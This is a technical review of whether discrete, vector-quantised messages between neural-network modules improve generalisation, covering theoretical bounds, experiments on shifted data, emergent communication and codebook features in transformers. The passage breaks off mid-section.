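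The simple bound applies to a frozen encoder trained on other data, provided that K counts every possible message. One second of speech may consist of 50 codes from a codebook of 1,000, which allows 1,000⁵⁰ messages. If the decoder can label each message independently, the bound gives no useful guarantee. That requires a decoder that treats similar messages similarly, which the limit on bits doesn't ensure.

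### The theorems of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues offer four theorems in support of discrete messages between modules. They use multi-head quantisation with G segments and L codebook vectors, so K = L^G. Theorems 1 and 2 compare discrete and continuous messages when the encoder and codebook are fixed, and Theorems 3 and 4 compare them when the encoder is also trained.

Theorem 1 concerns one message at a time. Each message contributes to the average loss an amount equal to its probability times the loss when it occurs. If the loss never exceeds α, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true contribution of every message differs from its contribution in the training data by at most

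α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The proof is short because the rest of the network receives the same vector whenever a given message occurs, so the loss for that message is fixed. The message's contributions to the average loss in the sample and in general can differ only because it was more or less common in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits that difference for one message. Covering all L^G messages at once adds the logarithm of their number, G ln L. The loss can depend on layers trained on the same examples because training those layers doesn't change how often each message occurs.

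In Liu and colleagues' example, G = 15 and L = 30, so G ln L is 51. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for one message is 0.0165α. A message with a frequency below 1.65%, both in the sample and in general, can't differ by that much anyway, so the theorem is informative only for the most common messages. At most 60 of the 1.4 × 10²² possible messages can have a probability above 1.65%.

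The theorem gives no useful bound on the total gap, because adding its bounds over all the messages gives about 2.4 × 10²⁰ α. A decoder can have a small error in the contribution of each message and still be wrong about most new inputs, as in the coin-flip example.

Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for a continuous vector of m numbers. It divides the space of vectors into small balls, and m ln(4√(nm)) replaces G ln L. An extra term allows for changes in the loss within a ball. Discretisation removes this term, because small changes that don't alter the code have no effect on the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues give an example in which m is about 100,000. With 100,000 training examples, the main term is 1.29 million, compared with 51 for the discrete message. Most of that difference comes from the length of the continuous vector, since a vector of six numbers gives 48.

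Theorem 3 limits the total gap for a whole model with two labels, including an encoder and codebook learned from the data. Its main term is

C √((4 L^G ln 2 + 2 ln(N/δ)) / n)

where C is the largest possible loss and N counts the small regions needed to cover every possible setting of the encoder and codebook. The number of messages now appears directly instead of through its logarithm, because the proof adds up errors over every combination of message and label. With G = 15 and L = 30, it would take about 4 × 10²² examples to bring this term down to C, even before counting the encoder. With 100,000 examples, the term is about 630 million times C.

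Theorem 4, which covers continuous messages, replaces L^G with the number of small balls needed to cover the space. Liu and colleagues estimate that a vector of 100 numbers needs up to 40¹⁰⁰ balls, or about 10¹⁶⁰. They conclude that discretisation greatly reduces the underlying dimensionality, but in this comparison neither bound gives any information about the actual gap.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues argue that loose bounds can be used to compare methods if the bounds are equally loose. Liu and colleagues say that their first two theorems are equally tight. But both theorems give upper limits that allow for unfavourable cases, and a trained continuous network may be much further below its limit than a discrete one. The theorems make it plausible that discretisation helps, but they do not show that the discrete network will generalise better.

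### Information in the code and in the encoder

Lorenzen and colleagues examined the dispute over whether ordinary networks compress their inputs during training. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies whether such compression would improve generalisation. It starts from a 2019 conjecture that resembles the counting bound but replaces the number of codes with 2^I(X;Z). The conjecture treats the encoder as fixed, and the paper cites a counterexample with a learned encoder from *Sample complexity of classification with compressed input* (Hafez Kolahi, 2020).

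Their first theorem keeps the encoder fixed. As the number of examples grows, the gap is at most of the order of

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

I(X;Z|Y) is the information the code carries about the input once the label is known. The bound seems to grow with the number of bits, which would be much better than growing with the number of codes. But it leaves out factors that may depend on the data and the codebook.

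The coin-flip example shows that these factors can be large. Its codes have 20 bits, one of which gives the label, so I(X;Z|Y) is about 19 bits. After conversion to natural logarithms, √(19 ln 2/100,000) is only 0.011, while the actual gap is 0.45. The theorem describes how the gap shrinks for a given problem as n grows, but it doesn't show that each additional bit adds little to the gap when n is fixed.

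Their second theorem allows a learned encoder and replaces I(X;Z|Y) with

I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)

where φ is the encoder and S is the training set. The new term measures how much the encoder reveals about its training examples. If the labels are coin flips, the memorising encoder reveals at least n bits about S, so the ratio inside the square root no longer shrinks as n grows. This removes the contradiction between a small code and a large gap.

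Kawaguchi and colleagues tested how well information in the code and information in the encoder predict the generalisation gap. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes while holding the estimated information in the code roughly constant. Information in the code alone had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap in loss, and adding information in the encoder raised the correlation to 0.41. In 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the same addition raised it from 0.71 to 0.85.

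The improvement on CIFAR-10 depends on how one summarises the layers and measures correlation. When averaged over layers, information in the code alone had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.86 for the best combined measure. The networks also differed in architecture, weight decay and batch size, any of which could affect both the information and the gap. They were not VQ models, and the researchers added noise to the layers' outputs for the measurements. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the information in a layer as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

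Other work uses description length instead of mutual information. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) compares the representations of the training and test sets with a reference distribution. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) describes how this can help when the encoder's outputs form tight clusters. Replacing each output with the centre of its cluster then causes little distortion, and the resulting bound can be small enough to be informative. Vector quantisation makes the same replacement, but the codebook size doesn't determine how the encoder arranges its outputs, and the benefit depends on that arrangement.

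### What controls the gap in a VQ-VAE

Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, study a model that reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label. They assume that the squared distance between any two inputs is less than Δ, so the reconstruction loss is also less than Δ. In their proof, they imagine drawing 2n examples and using a random half for training. They then ask how much the codes and the encoder reveal about which examples were in the training half. Their main result limits the average gap to

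3Δ √((A + B) / n) + Δ/√n

The quantity A is the information that the encoder and codebook contain about the training set. It is large if the encoder has memorised the examples. B is the information that the codes, listed separately for the two halves, give about the split once the encoder, codebook and all 2n examples are known.

The formula has no term for the size of the decoder. This makes sense because, as in the counting bound, a decoder of any size has only K possible outputs when there are K codes. But those outputs can still overfit when K is large, so the number of codes has to affect the generalisation gap somehow.

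Futami and Fujisawa first derive a version of the bound that compares the codes with a distribution fixed in advance. For an ordinary VQ layer and a uniform distribution, each of the n examples adds ln K to the numerator, so dividing by n leaves ln K however much data there is. Even with K = 2, the bound is at least 1.67Δ, more than the largest possible loss. They designed the version with A and B to avoid this problem, and argue that both become small relative to n if the encoder and the training method are sufficiently restricted.

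They also give a bound for quantisers that choose codes partly at random. With p encoder parameters, latent vectors of length d and n training examples, it scales roughly as √(pd ln n/n). The bound doesn't depend on the size of the decoder or on K, which can't be right for every codebook. For example, suppose all 2²⁰ black-and-white pictures of 20 pixels, with values of 0 and 1, are equally common. A fixed encoder gives each picture its own code and chooses that code almost every time. After training on 100,000 examples, the decoder reproduces the pictures it has seen and outputs grey, 0.5 for every pixel, for the other 91%.

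The training loss is almost zero, while the test loss is about 4.5. The squared distance between two pictures is at most 20, so Δ is just over 20. Because the encoder is fixed, its complexity adds nothing, and the bound reduces to Δ/√n, or about 0.06. The actual gap is 70 times as large. The same example shows that B can't always be small, because A is zero when the encoder and codebook are fixed. Limiting the encoder's complexity therefore isn't enough if the number of codes is unrestricted.

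Futami and Fujisawa's experiments give more support to their claim about the decoder. With 128 codes and a partly random quantiser, they enlarged the decoder in steps of about 74,000 parameters, and the generalisation gap hardly changed on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. With an ordinary VQ-VAE, enlarging the decoder from two blocks of layers to six tended to widen the gap, but further increases had little effect. Futami and Fujisawa suggest that a larger decoder can change which encoder training produces.

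They also varied K from 16 to 128. The quantities in their first bound rose with K, but a rising bound doesn't show that the actual gap rose. With both kinds of quantiser, the measured gap tended to grow when they lengthened the latent vectors. Vector length doesn't affect log2 K, so the limit on bits can't explain this result.

### New data from a different source

These guarantees assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Liu and colleagues are mainly interested in out-of-distribution tests, where the data differ systematically. For those tests there is no general guarantee, even with a small number of codes and a fixed encoder. Suppose a decoder gives the wrong label for one of its 1,024 codes, and that code accounts for 1% of the training inputs. If it accounts for half of the inputs in a new setting, the error rises from 1% to 50%, although the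 limit is still 10 bits.

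## Whether discrete communication improves generalisation in experiments

Liu and colleagues found that networks handled unfamiliar data better when their parts exchanged discrete messages instead of continuous ones. A follow-up reproduced only some of these gains. As the number of bits increased, performance peaked and then fell in some experiments, and levelled off or kept rising in others. The number of bits alone predicts little about performance, since systems that send about the same number can differ in success rate by 12 percentage points.

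### Where the quantiser sits

Liu and colleagues added a quantiser to three kinds of network and left the rest of each network unchanged. The first was a graph network, which has one vector for each object in a scene (a node) and one for each pair of objects (an edge). At every time step, the network changes node i by

f(node i, action on i, q(sum of the edges to i))

where f is a small network and q is the quantiser. The second was a transformer, whose positions exchange information through attention. They quantised the output of attention in the last two layers. The third was a modular recurrent network with six units, four of them active at a time, and they quantised what each unit reads from the others. All messages and all segments share one codebook.

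In all three designs, the receiver's own state bypasses the quantiser. The limit therefore applies to what the parts exchange, not what each part stores. In the transformer, the earlier layers still exchange continuous vectors, so positions can share information before the bottleneck.

A quantiser could help on unfamiliar data even without a tight limit on bits. Suppose every training scene has five objects, and the sums that reach a node are always close to 4 or 5. In a scene with two objects, the sum might be 1, which the rest of the network has never processed. The quantiser replaces it with the nearest codebook entry, so the node receives a familiar value, though it may be the wrong one for the scene.

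### Tests on shifted data

Discrete messages improved the results in all four tests, though only moderately in the one with handwritten digits. In the first, the graph network had to predict how objects move when pushed around a 5 by 5 grid, where walls and other objects can block them. It trained on scenes with five objects and was tested on scenes with three or two. In the second, three balls moved under the laws of physics, with a radius of 3 in training and 2 in testing. The modular network learned to add up a sequence of numbers followed by 500 meaningless symbols and was tested with 1,000. It also learned to recognise handwritten digits pixel by pixel at a resolution of 14 by 14 and was tested at other resolutions.

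Liu and colleagues also trained the graph network to predict the next frame in eight Atari games. They tested it on a different version of each game, starting from a different frame. The table gives the share of predictions that were closer to the true next state than any other candidate was. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the quantiser had no effect.

| Game | Continuous | Discrete | p-value |
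|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Liu and colleagues write that the improvement was significant in six games and marginally significant in the others. But only five of their p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Boxing's, at 0.69, isn't marginal. Running eight tests also raises the chance that one of them looks significant by accident. After the Holm correction, which allows for this, four games remain significant: Alien, BankHeist, Pong and SpaceInvaders. Even so, the average rose in all eight games, which would happen only about once in 256 times if the quantiser made no difference.

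The choice of tasks favoured discrete messages. Liu and colleagues looked for tasks in which communication matters, its content can be described in discrete terms, and the messages change between training and testing. The results show that quantisation can help under those conditions, but not how often they occur. The models were also small, and all the experiments took about 800 GPU hours in total.

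Liu and colleagues note that discrete messages can help only if the parts of the network have specialised and need to communicate. They also note that quantisation reduces the range of functions the network can represent, and suggest offsetting this with more segments and a larger codebook. Both changes let each message carry more bits, which is in tension with the idea that limiting bits is what improves generalisation.

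### Letting the network choose its capacity

*Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, a 2022 follow-up by several of the same researchers, builds on the observation that some inputs require longer descriptions than others. The network has a pool of quantisers with different numbers of segments G and codebook sizes L, and an attention mechanism selects one for each input. The loss includes a penalty proportional to G ln L, which discourages using more capacity than needed. In a second version, the quantisers are arranged in stages, each compressing the previous one's output, and the network selects one of the stages.

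The team repeated the prediction tests on the grid world and seven of the Atari games. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Continuous | Fixed quantiser | Adaptive | Adaptive, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| BankHeist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| MsPacman | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
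| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Grid world | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.692 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

The fixed quantiser, Liu and colleagues' method, scored below the continuous network in BankHeist, MsPacman and, very slightly, the grid world. BankHeist had the smallest p-value in the original experiments, although its gain was small compared with the variation between runs. Scores differ considerably between the two papers, so the set-ups can't have been identical. But a benefit that disappears when the set-up changes is less dependable than you would expect from a p-value of 0.00002.

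The team reports that adaptive capacity beat the fixed quantiser in seven of the eight tasks, using the better of the two adaptive versions in each task. Each version on its own won six. In MsPacman, both versions scored less than half as much as the fixed quantiser.

In two further tests, agents sent each other messages to cooperate on covering a set of landmarks without colliding, or on escaping from moving ghosts. Both adaptive versions beat the fixed quantiser at covering landmarks, but only the version with stages beat it at escaping ghosts. The fixed quantiser had one segment and 16 codes, or 4 bits, whereas the adaptive pool went up to four segments with 256 codes each, or 32 bits. The gains may therefore come from the higher maximum capacity rather than from adapting it.

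The network also tended to use less capacity in the games it predicted badly. The team suggests that hard games may need a tighter limit, or that training may fail to find the right capacity in those games. Only the first explanation would support the case for limiting bits.

### Whether there is a best number of bits

Liu and colleagues tested the transformer on Sort-of-CLEVR with different numbers of segments, or heads. In this task, the model receives a picture of coloured shapes and answers questions about one object, a relation between two objects, or a relation among three. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the variation between runs.

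| Messages | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.75 ± 0.83 | 76.00 ± 1.41 | 57.25 ± 1.30 |
| 1 head | 98.50 ± 0.50 | 80.50 ± 7.53 | 58.50 ± 4.72 |
| 8 heads | 98.75 ± 0.43 | 88.00 ± 0.82 | 62.67 ± 1.70 |
| 16 heads | 98.00 ± 0.89 | 84.00 ± 2.94 | 61.33 ± 2.62 |

Quantisation made little difference on questions about a single object, which can be answered with little communication between positions. On questions about two or three objects, eight heads did best. With a codebook of fixed size, eight heads carry eight times as many bits as one, so a looser bottleneck worked better than the tightest one on these questions.

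The evidence for a peak is suggestive but not strong. With three objects, the difference between 8 and 16 heads is smaller than the variation between runs. The results with one head varied so much that unstable training may explain part of its worse performance. Changing the number of heads also changes the length of each segment, so the form of the code varied along with the number of bits. Liu and colleagues describe no systematic difference between the training and test pictures, so the task measures ordinary generalisation.

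Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) report a clearer peak in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*. They trained image encoders with discrete codes and raised a penalty on the entropy of the codes step by step, saving a series of encoders that ranged from detailed to crude. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its codes with very few labelled examples.

One test used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The encoders first learned its ten classes. The new task was to sort the pictures into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example of each. Accuracy rose as the codes became coarser, peaked at about 70%, and then fell.

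Both halves of this curve have a simple explanation. A detailed encoder had separate codes for two kinds of handbag, so a label for one kind gives the classifier little information about the other. A crude encoder gave T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses the same code. The new task counts dresses as "everything else", so the classifier will mislabel some of the pictures whichever label it gives that code.

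The peak appeared only when there were few labelled examples. With plenty, all sufficiently detailed encoders did about equally well. This fits the theory for a fixed encoder, where each additional code needs more examples. The best number of bits therefore depends on the new task and the amount of data, and the developer may not know either in advance. Peng and colleagues propose showing people pictures of what each code stands for and letting them choose the encoder. In their study, participants picked levels of detail close to the best.

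Combining several codes into one message made the results worse in this test. Peng and colleagues argue that many codes together start to behave like a continuous vector, which takes more examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues got better results when they went from one head to eight, but their transformer trained on the task itself and didn't have to learn from three labels.

### When more bits kept helping

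In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022), a speaker knows the location of a target on a plane and sends one message to a listener, who has to go there. The paper's method, VQ-VIB, combines a fixed-size codebook with the noise and KL penalty of a VAE, so the weight of the penalty controls how many bits the speaker uses.

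With a higher penalty, the speaker divided the plane into fewer, larger regions, and the listener ended up further from the target. Increasing the codebook from 9 vectors to 100 (3.2 to 6.6 bits) brought the team's performance close to that of a team whose speaker sent continuous messages. Tucker and colleagues treat the continuous speaker's performance as the upper bound, which makes sense for this task because every extra bit locates the target more precisely and the test targets come from the same distribution as the training targets.

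In their second task, in which the speaker has to describe one of 330 colours, a penalty on bits helped to make the agents' code more like human colour terms, which is a separate aim from doing well on new data. When training rewarded only success in the game, the agents' colour categories differed a lot from those of human languages, with an average dissimilarity of 0.42. Adding the penalty and a reward for describing the colour accurately reduced the dissimilarity to 0.16.

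### Equal bits with unequal results

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, studied four agents that search a 20 by 20 grid for targets. Each agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around it. At each step, a small network called a gate decides whether the agent sends a message. Each message is one of 16 codes, or 4 bits.

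The gated agents succeeded in 38.8% of episodes and used 800 bits per episode. Agents that didn't communicate succeeded in 13.8%, and agents that shared their complete observations succeeded in 35.2%. Enlarging the network of the agents that shared everything raised their success rate to 36.1%, still slightly below the gated agents' rate (p = 0.048).

Farooq and Iqbal list 2,800 bits per episode for the agents that shared everything, which is probably too low. With no penalty on communication, the quantised agents sent 2,891 bits, or about 723 messages. If the agents that shared everything sent about as many messages, each message would have had fewer than 4 bits to describe 25 grid cells. The true reduction may therefore be larger than the 71% Farooq and Iqbal report.

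They also varied the number of bits by making the gate stricter, which sends fewer messages, or the codebook larger, which makes each message longer. When the codebook varies, the bit totals are in the ratio 3:4:6, which corresponds to codebooks of 8, 16 and 64 vectors.

| What changes | Bits per episode | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 200 | 18.9 |
| Gate | 450 | 32.1 |
| Gate | 800 | 38.8 |
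| Gate | 1,201 | 35.2 |
| Codebook | 600 | 36.2 |
| Codebook | 800 | 38.8 |
| Codebook | 1,201 | 39.1 |

Success peaked at 800 bits when the gate changed but levelled off when the codebook changed. At 1,201 bits in total, about 300 messages of 4 bits gave 35.2% success, while 200 messages of 6 bits gave 39.1%. The drop at 1,201 bits therefore came from sending more messages rather than more total information.

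The timing of messages had a much larger effect. Agents that sent messages on a fixed schedule used 850 bits and succeeded in only 26.5% of episodes. Agents that used the same quantiser but sent messages at random times used 1,400 bits and succeeded in 22.1%. The trained gate sent most messages when an agent found a target, met an obstacle or got in another agent's way, and almost none during routine movement. All these results come from one artificial task, a limitation that Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

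The form of the message also matters, even when the number of bits is the same. Tucker and colleagues compared VQ-VIB with speakers that send one-hot vectors and with an older method that learns a prototype vector for each symbol. At any given number of measured bits, VQ-VIB guided the listener better than either. This seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues' result in favour of one-hot vectors, but the distance between codes may matter more here, as it may for the simulated robots of Scannell and colleagues. Codebook vectors for neighbouring places can lie close together, and the listener can use this.

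Liu and colleagues' control experiments show that discreteness alone doesn't produce the full gain, since the results also depended on what the network quantised and how. In the graph network, quantising each edge before the sum gave much worse results than quantising the sum, and the results varied widely between runs. In the modular network, quantising the inputs or the updates to each unit's state improved on the continuous version on the adding task, but by much less than quantising the messages did. The Gumbel-softmax, a different way of training a network to choose a code, did worse than picking the nearest vector.

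### A separate codebook for each number

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) changed the shape of the code to make it easier to interpret. They aimed for disentanglement, where each number in the code describes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or size. Such a code might generalise better, because a decoder that has learned colour and size separately could handle a new combination of the two.

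Their method works like finite scalar quantisation, except that training adjusts the levels for each number. Two numbers with five levels each allow 25 messages, or 4.6 bits, the same as a codebook of 25 vectors. But moving one level on the grid shifts five messages together, whereas moving one codebook vector changes only one message. This encourages the decoder to give each level the same meaning wherever it occurs.

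Hsu and colleagues measure disentanglement with mutual information. For each number in the code, they calculate how much information it carries about each property, as a fraction of that property's entropy. They divide the largest fraction by the sum of the fractions, then rescale the result so that 0 means no specialisation and 1 means the number carries information about only one property. With two properties, a number with fractions of 0.8 for colour and 0.2 for size has a ratio of 0.8 and a rescaled score of 0.6.

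On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, latent quantisation scored an average of 0.99 on a measure of whether each number in the code represents only one property. The numbers in an ordinary autoencoder's code carried little information about any single property. β-TCVAE, a continuous method, scored higher than latent quantisation on the reverse measure, whether each property appears in only one number (0.62 against 0.53).

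Hsu and colleagues achieved this by combining quantisation with unusually strong weight decay, which pulls all the network's weights towards zero and so favours simple functions. Their ablations show that neither was enough without the other. This supports the assumption in the case for scarce bits that a code keeps its meaning only if the network also prefers simple rules.

*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) compares codebooks of single numbers with codebooks of vectors on Shapes3D. The vector codebooks led to notably worse disentanglement, even though both codes were discrete. But disentanglement scores describe how a code is organised, and a well-organised code won't necessarily do better on shifted data.

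### Quantising where a transformer looks

*Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (Jiang, Zhou and Bansal, 2024) uses a small codebook to help transformers handle new combinations of familiar words. In one test, from the SCAN benchmark, a model must turn commands such as "walk around left" into a list of actions. The word "jump" appears only by itself in training, but the test uses it in phrases such as "jump twice".

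Their model sorts words into classes and gives all the words in a class the same code. An extra term in the loss favours classes that a model can predict from the classes of the surrounding words, which tends to group words with the same grammatical role. The model computes its attention weights from the codes but applies them to the words themselves. With six classes, a code carries at most log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. This limit applies only to the information used to compute the weights, because the identity of each word passes through without quantisation. If "jump" and "walk" have the same code, the model uses the same attention weights for "jump twice" and "walk twice".

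| Version of the model | Accuracy on new "jump" phrases (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40.0 |
| Quantised words, ordinary attention | 53.8 |
| Attention based on codes, ordinary VQ | 78.4 |
| Attention based on codes, grammatical classes | 99.4 |

Most of the gain comes from basing attention on the codes, and only a small part comes from quantising the words. Ordinary VQ in the same position was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 34 points between runs. On a similar test, in which the word "right" appears in new phrases, the full method raised accuracy from 69.5% to 99.6%.

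One observation directly supports the case for scarcity. With 12 classes instead of 6, the model gave "jump" a class separate from "walk" and "run" and could no longer treat the words alike, whereas the smaller codebook forced them to share a code. Besides a small codebook, the model needed many examples of the single-word commands, which show that "jump" and "walk" can occur in the same position. Accuracy was below 5% with 10 copies of each command and perfect with 1,000.

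With more varied training data, a network can learn the regularity that the quantiser builds in, so it doesn't need the codebook. An ordinary transformer trained with 20 times as many different verbs also reached 100%, and its attention was almost identical for "walk around left" and "jump around left".

In natural language, this regularity is too strict. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. A model that gives "big" and "small" the same code would have to use the same attention in both sentences. On a test of English-to-Chinese translation with new phrases, basing attention on the codes lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 61.1 with ordinary attention to 59.9.

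Jiang and colleagues therefore made a softer version for natural language. Attention works on the unquantised words as usual, and the loss pulls its output towards the output it would have produced from the codes. In their main comparison, this raised the score from 60.5 to 62.8 and cut the share of new phrases with translation errors from 29.6% to 18.1%. It also improved ordinary translation between English and German or French by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The finished model has no discrete bottleneck in its attention, so a limit on bits can't explain these gains. The codes helped by shaping the training, as the quantised targets do in wav2vec 2.0.

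### Adapting to a changing world

Meyer and colleagues tested how quickly an agent adapts when its surroundings keep changing. The agent moves through a small grid world towards a goal, and in a harder version it first has to pick up a key and open a door. The walls and objects move every 40,000 steps in the simpler version and every 100,000 in the harder one.

They compared four ways of representing what the agent sees. The first trains the whole agent on rewards alone. The other three use autoencoders, one with an ordinary continuous code, one with a continuous code that is mostly zeros, and one, a VQ-VAE, with one-hot codes. The sparse continuous code is the useful control because it is sparse like one-hot codes but can take intermediate values. The table gives the average reward per layout with 95% confidence intervals.

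| Representation | Simpler world | World with key and door |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| One-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

In the simpler world, the sparse continuous code gave about two thirds of the improvement that one-hot codes brought over ordinary continuous ones. In the harder world it gave a little over a third, though the intervals for the two continuous codes overlap there. Much of the benefit is therefore available without discrete codes. The rest could come from discreteness, from using only zeros and ones, or from differences in what the autoencoders learned, since this experiment didn't give them the same information to represent.

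When the layout changed, the VQ-VAE's reconstruction error rose less than the continuous autoencoders' did, which suggests that its codes still described the new scenes fairly well. In separate tests of world models, the discrete model, which used one-hot codes, predicted rare events more accurately than the continuous models, which often failed to predict that the agent would pick up the key or go through the door. The discrete code carried enough information to represent these events, which critics expect a small code to drop.

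But the VQ-VAE learned more slowly than the other two autoencoders. When the agent began learning from rewards straight away in a fixed world, the VQ-VAE's one-hot codes gave the worst results of the three. For the comparison in the table, Meyer and colleagues trained the autoencoders first. They argue that an agent that keeps learning for a long time can make up for the slow start by adapting faster later.

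## What a language model loses when its hidden layers are quantised

A language model with 410 million parameters can still write grammatical text when each attention head has to build its output from eight learned vectors, called codes, but it predicts text only about as well as a model less than half its size. It also becomes easier to inspect, because some codes respond to particular topics and steer the text when researchers switch them on. Because the codes work in combination, these results don't show that a single code of log2 K bits per layer would be enough.

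### Where the codes go

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman added codebooks to trained transformers. At each chosen point, the model replaces its current vector with the sum of the k codebook vectors closest to it in direction. With k = 2 and the four codebook vectors from the first worked example, (1.4, 0.5) becomes (2, 1) + (1, −2) = (3, −1). The team then trained the whole model further on next-token prediction so that it could adapt to the codes. When they froze the model and trained only the codebooks, its accuracy on Wikipedia text was 31% instead of 46%, although they didn't tune the settings for that comparison.

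A transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream, to which every attention head and feedforward block adds its output. The codebooks quantise these outputs before they are added, so the running total bypasses the codebooks. Only attention heads bring in information from other tokens. If every head has a codebook, everything the model computes at a token depends only on that token and the codes, so all information about the earlier text passes through the codes. If only the feedforward blocks have codebooks, the heads bring in that information unquantised.

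With 10,000 vectors per codebook and k = 8, each codebook in the main model can pass on at most 91 bits per token, as calculated earlier. Each of the 16 heads in a layer has its own codebook. A head outputs 64 numbers, which take 1,024 bits at 16 bits each, so the codebook reduces this about 11-fold. Together, a layer's heads can pass on at most 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token, and all 24 layers about 35,000. The model was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which take about 15,000 bits at 15 bits per token. The codes at a single token therefore have enough total capacity, in principle, to hold the whole sequence twice.

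### A machine with 100 states

The first test of the method used data with a known structure. An imaginary machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves at random from each state to one of ten others. A small four-layer transformer reads the state numbers digit by digit and learns to continue the sequence. The table gives the share of moves in the transformer's output that the machine allows.

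| Codebooks | Codes used | Bits per codebook | Allowed moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8 |
| Attention only | 1 of 2,000 | 11 | 96.4 |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 of 10,000 | 13 | 63.7 |
| Attention and feedforward | 4 of 2,000 | 39 | 76.3 |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 of 20,000 | 184 | 91.5 |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 of 20,000 | 1,112 | 95.8 |

Limiting each attention head to one code barely reduced accuracy. When the feedforward blocks also had codebooks, one code per block was far too few, and the model came close to its original accuracy only with 128. A single code has enough nominal capacity, since one of 10,000 codes can carry 13.3 bits. The next digit depends on at most 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, which take 9.4 bits to tell apart. But the last feedforward layer used only 247 of its codes, so low effective capacity may be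 part of the reason one code fell short. A block limited to one code also can't combine several partial results in its output.

The team chose the one-code model for closer inspection despite its poor accuracy. Its feedforward layers have 128 neurons each, fewer than the 686 combinations, so a neuron usually has to respond to several of them, which is known as superposition. The codes separated the states much better than single neurons did. When a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5%.

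Replacing one state's codes with another's in the feedforward layers shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state. Doing so in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the model stores the state mainly across several feedforward layers.

### The cost in language models

The team tried several arrangements of codebooks in the 410-million-parameter model and trained every version on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the bits per layer on the assumption that every codebook has 10,000 vectors, the default size.

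| Version | Bits per layer | Loss | Next token correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.5 |
| No codebooks, 160 million parameters | – | 2.72 | 46.8 |
| Feedforward, 100 codes | 804 | 3.03 | 42.5 |
| Attention, 8 codes per head | 1,456 | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| Feedforward, 16 segments with 64 codes each | 8,866 | 2.57 | 48.5 |
| Attention, 64 codes per head | 8,866 | 2.55 | 48.4 |

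*Codebook Features* describes the drop in performance as modest. With eight codes per head, the model needs about half a bit more to predict each token, and it does slightly worse than the ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The loss falls as the bits per layer rise, and the two arrangements with equal capacity have almost equal losses. This pattern suggests that each restriction on bits raises the loss, though four versions with codebooks in different places are too few to establish a rule. The codebooks also halved the speed of text generation, even with a fast search for the most similar vectors.

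A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost less. Its loss was 1.57 both without codebooks and with 100 codes in its feedforward block, and 1.66 with eight codes per head.

### Codes as detectors and switches

In the language models, the team found codes that respond to months, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and descriptions of fighting. They wrote simple text patterns for some of these and measured each code's precision, which is how often the text matched the pattern when the code was active. The average was over 30% higher than for the best neurons. This comparison favours the codes, because the team first picked codes that looked meaningful and then wrote patterns to match them. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges in its summary that many codes in the larger model appear uninterpretable at a glance.

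To steer the model, the team looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and seemed to stand for its topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model wrote. In one version they replaced only the least similar of a head's eight codes with the topic code, and in the other they replaced all eight with copies of it. The table gives the percentage of texts that mentioned the topic.

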